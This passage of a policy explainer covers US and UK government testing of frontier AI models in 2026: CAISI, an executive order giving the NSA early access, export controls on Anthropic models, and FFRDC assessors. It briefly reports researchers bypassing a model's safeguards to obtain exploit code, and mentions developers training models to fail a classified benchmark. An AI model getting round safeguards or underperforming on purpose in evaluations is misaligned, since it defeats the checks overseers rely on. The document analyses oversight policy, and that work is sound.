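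The pause was only partial. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and later that month CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In October CAISI and two security agencies issued guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), advises developers to notify the government of such incidents and to share information about them publicly.

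Both July assessments concerned Chinese models, so the pause seems to have mainly affected American ones. American agencies and businesses have the most reason to want those results, and the centre's agreements give it access that few other testers have.

Members of both parties have objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that its findings help American companies and warn them about unsafe Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the department why the reports had been blocked. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda, although Trump had directed it to study them in his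 AI plan. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either.

### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

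Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work and soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that officials who work near the president will have more prominence and perhaps more money.

Recent events support part of the optimistic view. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reports that its results had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision instead. The centre's distance from the White House had not made its evidence more influential, and an official inside the White House might at least be listened to.

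The evidence for lost independence is stronger, though. Cairncross helped to stop the centre's reports, and under the plan he would supervise some of its senior staff. If they found a serious fault in a model that the White House wanted to promote, they would have to report it to the people with the most reason to keep it quiet. The extra influence is still only a hope, since the centre had neither a permanent director nor a larger annual budget when the Associated Press reported on the new arrangement.

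OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen the centre. Developers also promote private evaluation firms, whose access they can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if companies choose their own evaluators. The best argument for government testing is that the centre can use classified knowledge, but customers will find it hard to value tests whose results they never see.

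### The House bill

A bill in the House of Representatives would give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. After the committee vote, the full House and the Senate still had to pass it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

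Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the figure later. According to Transformer, a House rule limited how much the committee could authorise. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

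A statute would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close the centre or rewrite its duties, and might make recruitment easier. But the bill would mostly let the centre continue its present work, and would place no new legal duty on developers to submit models or act on test results. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it further powers.

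Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a broader bill. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Most Democrats do not support the bill because it would also override many state AI laws.

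## The 2026 US order on early access to frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to show the government any model that is unusually good at hacking before they give it to outside partners. CAISI was already testing unreleased models under its own agreements, but the order gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Participation is formally voluntary, but ten days after the signing the government used export law in a way that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

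The order followed Anthropic's April preview of Claude Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that defend networks, through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced an expansion of the programme from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order sets up a similar arrangement as a government procedure.

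### What Section 3 provides

The main provisions are in Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the process. Other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, have only a consulting role.

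Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. It is not entirely clear whether this means setting the threshold, as Tom's Hardware reads it, or deciding whether a particular model crosses it, as Hickok (2026) reads it in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. On either reading, the NSA has a large part in setting the standard because it also helps to build the benchmark.

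Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property, and limit how officials use what they receive.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Mondaq notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models for defence. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* questions whether such organisations have the staff to run these tools securely.

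Section 3(c) provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies therefore cannot base a licensing system on Section 3, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it to challenge a designation.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, saying he did not want to weaken America's lead over China. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut to 30 days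 a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases.

### An imagined model, day by day

Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron and wants to follow the process. The order sets only the maximum length of the government's access, so the other intervals in this timetable are assumptions.

| Day | What happens | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks whether Heron is covered | How early a developer should ask |
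| 2–10 | Agencies run the classified benchmark | How long they may take |
| 11 | The NSA's director decides that Heron is covered | Whether the developer can appeal or see the full result |
| 12 | Government testers get access | Whether they get weights, or a version without safeguards |
| 12–41 | Officials and the developer agree on a list of partners | Who has the last word on a name |
| 42 | Trusted partners get Heron and start repairing their systems | How long they have it to themselves |
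| 63 | The developer releases Heron to the public | Whether officials can ask for more time |

In this example, the process takes about nine weeks, but the government has the model to itself for only 30 days. That period ends when the trusted partners receive Heron, possibly well before its public release.

Sacks's claim that the process need not delay a release therefore depends on the developer starting it early. If Heron still needs six weeks of training and safety work on day 1, the first 41 days may not delay its release. But the government would then be testing a development checkpoint rather than the version that partners receive.

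If the testers discover on day 35 that Heron can break into a power station's control systems, Section 3 gives them no power to stop the release. They can ask the developer to wait, but if it refuses, they have to look for the authority in another law.

### The restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government used another law almost immediately. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Glasswing partners. In a letter received on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either version without a licence.

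Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with the report could check its claims.

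The government gave more than one explanation. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

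Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he lifted the 18-day-old controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI evaluated the new safeguards and the ones Fable 5 had when Commerce acted, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

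Anthropic also committed to giving designated government officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, reporting serious bypasses quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, so the restrictions did not produce all of it. But by the end of the dispute, the government had a public promise from Anthropic of much the same access that the order asks developers to volunteer. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

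### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department had never used such a letter so broadly, although it often uses them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

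The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

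Both powers apply to exports and similar transfers. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", but answering a prompt probably does not release a model's technology, because the user sees only the answer, not the weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that using software remotely was not in itself an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

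The government's best answer may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities this way, access gives away some of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original source code from it.

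Another weakness of the military intelligence regulation as a basis for the letter is that it concerns particular countries, while the restrictions covered foreign nationals everywhere. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority "plausible", while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain". Commerce lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, but another developer could still receive a similar letter.

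### Who received the models

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of trusted partners. It had planned an open launch but limited access at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The delay lasted at least 12 days and came before the agencies had finished the framework.

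In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, now needed government approval. The White House disputed this account and called participation "voluntary". Even if a developer joins freely, officials may make the final decision on its partners. The order describes a joint choice and has no rule for settling disagreements.

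### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August, White House staff presented it to invited companies. Industry had already seen a draft and sent back changes, but nobody at the meeting was allowed to scan or photograph the final text, so the companies must rely largely on memory, as Mitchell reported.

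Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. A few of the framework's terms have leaked, and it reportedly places no restrictions on open models after their release (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). Mitchell found that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

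On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The order provides for 30 days of access only to models above the threshold. But the NSA has to test a model to find out whether it is above the threshold, so it has reason to want access to far more models than it will eventually designate.

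The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported, and on 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Smaller developers complained that the secrecy could give those already inside the process a head start (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join without reading the terms. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for publication (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

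On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). In the accord, which the White House published, the companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and give the results to a board committee. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The companies arrange these checks themselves, and the checks don't replace government access to models.

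### How voluntary the scheme is

The text of the order supports the White House. It contains no penalty for refusing, and Section 3(c) rules out a licence. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that developers can decline the program but not the NSA's designation. However, the agency would find it hard to test an unreleased model that the developer refuses to hand over, so the designation may come only once the model is public. The designation has no legal consequence under the order, though it might influence what officials do under other laws.

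The events of June give critics a stronger argument. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Anthropic restrictions threaten every other developer and that the whole arrangement amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

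The restrictions came before the framework existed, so they were not a punishment for staying out of it. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so cooperation doesn't protect a developer from an export order. The episode also shows that the government can make a developer withdraw a model within hours, which gives officials much more leverage when they ask for early access.

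Suppose taking part would delay a launch by three days, and refusing would make an 18-day shutdown more likely. Counting only lost days, a developer should take part if refusing raises the chance of a shutdown by more than about 17 percentage points (3 ÷ 18). If taking part delayed the launch by the full 30 days, the developer would lose fewer days by refusing, even if an 18-day shutdown were certain to follow. Real shutdowns do more harm than the lost days alone, because they take away a product that customers already use and nobody knows how long they will last. A company that sells to federal agencies may also fear losing its contracts.

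For the largest American developers, the scheme seems voluntary in law but risky to refuse. The government has less leverage over foreign developers and those that have already published their weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if a major developer declines to take part.

### One agency and a secret standard

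Hickok mainly objects that the NSA, an intelligence agency, judges models in secret by a standard that outsiders cannot see. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. A developer whose staff lack security clearances might not learn why its model qualified. Outsiders also cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

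The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly giving one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Neither cited a case of this happening under the framework.

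The NSA also has an organisational conflict of interest. It helps defend American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and an unknown flaw in widely used software is useful for both. For up to 30 days before the trusted partners get access, it may have a model that finds such flaws. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the model, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework. Under a presidential memorandum of 5 June, national security agencies must also make the best models widely available to their own staff, so the NSA may be testing models it wants to use.

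There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Hickok acknowledges that publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A set of working attacks could also help criminals directly. Developers who could see the questions could train a model to fail them so that it stays below the threshold.

These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the exact threshold. They don't justify hiding how long a decision takes, how the government chooses partners, whether a developer can appeal or how many models have been designated. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A second body with security clearance could also check the NSA's decisions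 without publishing the test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors to the process.

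## Federally funded research centres as outside assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal to have federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) assess frontier models for the government. MITRE, a non-profit corporation, runs several of these centres for different agencies. Carnegie Mellon University runs another, the Software Engineering Institute, for the Defense Department. The nuclear weapons laboratories are also FFRDCs, and their work with Anthropic and OpenAI gives some idea of how well these centres can test AI.

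### How an FFRDC works

The current rules are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Department of Defense adopted this version on 1 February 2026 (*Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*), and the Department of Energy's contracting offices follow the same text (*Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 35*, 2025).

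A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) does long-term research or development that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors could do as well. A university, non-profit organisation or industrial firm can operate one, under an agreement with the sponsoring agency that lasts up to five years. Before the agreement can be renewed, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre and whether the centre has stayed objective. The rules encourage long relationships because they help a centre keep good staff and understand its sponsor's needs.

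A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) gets special access to government staff and buildings, and to sensitive and proprietary data belonging to the government and its suppliers. In return, it must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its access to compete with private companies, nor may it bid against them for federal contracts, except those to run an FFRDC. It can work for other agencies if the private sector cannot do the job.

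These limits suit AI testing, because a developer has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to a body that cannot sell a rival product. But they apply only to the centre, not to the operator's other units, so Carnegie Mellon could bid for a federal AI contract that its Software Engineering Institute could not.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is a government agency, but the three weapons laboratories it sponsors, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are FFRDCs. Triad National Security, a private company, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA.

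### The October 2026 proposal

Mingyan Liu's Federation of American Scientists proposal would change the June order on early access to frontier models. Under the order, as Liu reads it, the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the responsible agencies has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake.

Liu suggests that the Pentagon designate qualified federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Software Engineering Institute, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, all of which have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

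FedRAMP, the American government's approval scheme for cloud services, is the model for this division of labour. It has worked with agencies and third-party assessors since 2011, according to FedRAMP's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*. An assessor examines a service's security, and officials then decide whether the government can accept the remaining risk.

FedRAMP differs from Liu's plan in two ways. A cloud company normally hires and pays its own assessor, which is the arrangement Liu wants to avoid. The company also needs approval for agencies to use its service, so it has a strong reason to cooperate and fix faults. The voluntary June order contains no comparable incentive.

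Liu's main argument for FFRDCs is that their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess and have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. This is an advantage over an evaluator who needs a developer's next contract, but the regulation doesn't guarantee it. Each agreement must state whether the centre may accept work from anyone other than its sponsor, and the definition of a "nonsponsor" includes organisations outside the government. The rule gives public bodies and non-profits as examples of permitted clients, but the list isn't exhaustive.

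A sponsor could therefore allow its centre to take a developer's money. If the Pentagon adopted Liu's plan, it could ban this in the agreements. It could also require each operator to disclose what its other units receive from developers, since a university might depend on a company's research grants even if its FFRDC did not.

### Testing Claude for nuclear risks

Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024, because a company alone lacks the classified knowledge needed to test for nuclear risks. Later that year, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

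According to Anthropic, NNSA staff then spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude. Afterwards, the agency drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than, say, nuclear medicine or energy policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier that screens conversations.

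The two sides still had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two sides repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a much higher share than in real life. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about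 a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in practice. Suppose 100,000 people ask Claude about nuclear topics and ten of them want to build a weapon. A classifier with a 1% rate would probably catch at least nine of the ten, but would also flag about 1,000 innocent people.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. It flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, but a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

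The project produced a working safeguard, and other agencies could copy its clever exchange of artificial prompts. The project is weaker evidence for using FFRDCs as independent assessors, because government staff did the year of testing. Anthropic credits the national laboratories with helping to build the classifier but doesn't describe what they did. Anthropic also published the results, but left out what the NNSA's testers had learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge.

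### An experiment with ChatGPT at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced in July 2024 that it would work with OpenAI to test how well GPT-4o, which could handle images and speech, helped experts with biological laboratory tasks. Earlier studies had mostly examined whether AI helps people plan an experiment, but carrying out the plan takes practical skill.

The published experiment used novices and a different model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Five of them, chosen at random, had only internet access, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. The task took about three days and required each volunteer to put new DNA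 into the bacteria, grow them, trigger production of the protein and prepare a sample for analysis. Anyone who failed could try again.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Ten people are too few to show much, even though the result in the first row looks impressive. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which made the two groups harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge that its results are not statistically significant.

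The laboratory's publicity was less careful. Five months before the paper appeared, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

Watching the volunteers was probably more useful than counting their successes. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biology equipment, which might hinder an unskilled attacker.

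Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget. OpenAI supplied the models and technical help but, according to the paper, no money. This supports Liu's argument about funding, although the laboratory still depended on OpenAI for access and advice.

### Non-profit and private evaluators

Active Site, an outside group, has since run a far larger experiment of the same kind. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. All could use the internet, and half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, according to the paper on the trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

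The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks. The group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual steps, which suggests some benefit, but the same people attempted many of the steps, so the results are not independent. The trial is much stronger evidence than the Los Alamos pilot, and producing it did not require an FFRDC.

Outside evaluators can also get models before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has published its own results on pre-release checkpoints, one of which outscored every human specialist on a test of practical virology. Private companies can also work with the government. FedScoop reported that Scale AI developed chemistry questions with CAISSI.

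The table compares the usual position of each kind of evaluator. Individual contracts can change any of these terms.

| | FFRDC | Non-profit evaluator | Private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mainly its government sponsor | Grants, and sometimes fees from developers | Customers and investors, who may include developers |
| Access to closed models | Whatever the developer grants, perhaps with the sponsor's help | Whatever the developer grants | Whatever the developer grants |
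| Secret information | Often has cleared staff and secure buildings | Usually little | Varies; some defence contractors have both |
| Freedom to publish | The sponsor and secrecy rules can limit it | Fairly free, unless an access agreement limits it | Clients and access agreements can limit it |

An FFRDC's clearest advantage is therefore its ability to handle secrets. This matters a great deal for nuclear weapons and the NSA's classified cyber tests, but much less for the biology experiments, where the researchers used safe materials and could publish their work.

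A non-profit evaluator may be better placed than an FFRDC to publish its findings. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of reviews under the June order or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An FFRDC that joined those reviews would presumably have to keep the same information secret. Its work might improve the NSA's decisions, but the public would have no way of knowing whether it did.

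A rival plan would keep private evaluators but change how they get work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers who opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The industry would still partly fund the auditors, but a developer could no longer reward a lenient one by hiring it again. This would address much of the problem that leads Liu to prefer FFRDCs. It could also use more of the people who already know how to test frontier models, though it would not by itself give them security clearances.

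### Dependence on the sponsor

An FFRDC that takes no money from developers still relies on its sponsor. All four of Liu's candidates work mainly for the defence establishment. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs its computing centre for the NSA, so under Liu's plan that centre could end up checking the judgement of the agency that pays for it.

The government's disputes with AI companies can affect the laboratories it funds. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cited an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. That review would presumably include the work on nuclear safeguards. *Can your lab still use Claude?*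 (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using the model. A centre in that position might hesitate to publish a favourable assessment of Anthropic, or might lose access to the model halfway through a test.

The five-year agreements offer some protection, because a sponsor cannot easily replace a centre after one unwelcome report. The government could add to that protection by choosing a centre with a different sponsor. For example, MITRE runs a cybersecurity FFRDC for NIST. That centre would be somewhat more independent of the NSA, but it would still answer to the same administration.

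### Time and money

Los Alamos published its paper 17 months after its announcement, when the o1 model was about a year old. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that experiments with people take weeks to months and that running them for every new model is impractical. The Active Site trial alone lasted almost twice the 30 days that the June order allows for government access.

The Los Alamos researchers suggest running a few large experiments to find where AI helps people most, then building automated tests for those areas that can keep up with new releases. This seems the best answer to the problem of delay, although the tests would need rechecking against human performance as models and their users change.

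Lawrence Livermore has already helped build Mjölnir, a testbed where utilities, grid operators and others in the energy industry can test AI models repeatedly. Users upload models, attack them and compare how easily each one leaks information or is manipulated, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Like the reusable tests that Chadda and colleagues proposed, Mjölnir can examine a closed frontier model only if the developer supplies a copy.

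Liu argues that the extra cost of using FFRDCs is manageable, because the proposed centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This saves the expense of creating a new institution, which would also require a report to Congress and a 60-day wait if the Pentagon wanted to fund it as an FFRDC. But if each assessment occupied ten specialists for six weeks, and a specialist cost $400,000 a year including overheads, one assessment would still cost about $460,000. Twenty a year would cost about $9.2 million, nearly as much as Congress allotted to CAISI for 2026.

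### Scarce expertise and joint projects

Technical staff also don't necessarily know how to get the most out of a frontier model. The nuclear laboratories know far more about weapons than any AI company does, but they have less of an advantage in AI, and Los Alamos relied on OpenAI for insight into how the company's models work. An FFRDC can usually pay more than the civil service, but AI developers can offer far more than either.

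Mixed teams could help, with an FFRDC supplying classified knowledge and secure rooms while specialists from non-profit evaluators design the prompts and run the model. The government would also have to keep some experts of its own. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires an agency to have people who can judge an FFRDC's work before it sets one up, and an agency that could not understand an assessment would in effect be leaving the final decision to the assessor.

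The laboratories gain expertise by working with developers, but this work also makes them less independent. Federal policy now encourages the laboratories to collaborate with frontier AI companies, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. While Los Alamos was studying the biological risks of OpenAI's models, OpenAI announced that it would put a model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. About 15,000 scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were to have access to it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Claude was available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 staff, and at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

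A laboratory that relies on a company's model for its own research may not want to report that the model is dangerous, even if the company pays it nothing. One remedy is to assign each assessment to a centre that has no project with the developer, though this will become harder as more laboratories adopt the leading models. If no such centre has the right knowledge, the sponsor could use a separate team whose managers have no part in the joint project, and disclose the relationship to whoever makes the final decision.

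## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, often before their release. It is an office within the Cabinet Office and has no separate legal status, and no law requires developers to share anything with it. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless gave it early access to their main models. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from AISI, and the White House reportedly asked American companies to let US agencies test their models first.

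### Status, money and staff

The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it would test advanced systems, carry out research, and exchange information with companies and other governments. It would not regulate, declare a system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Ministers justified the institute partly by arguing that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models.

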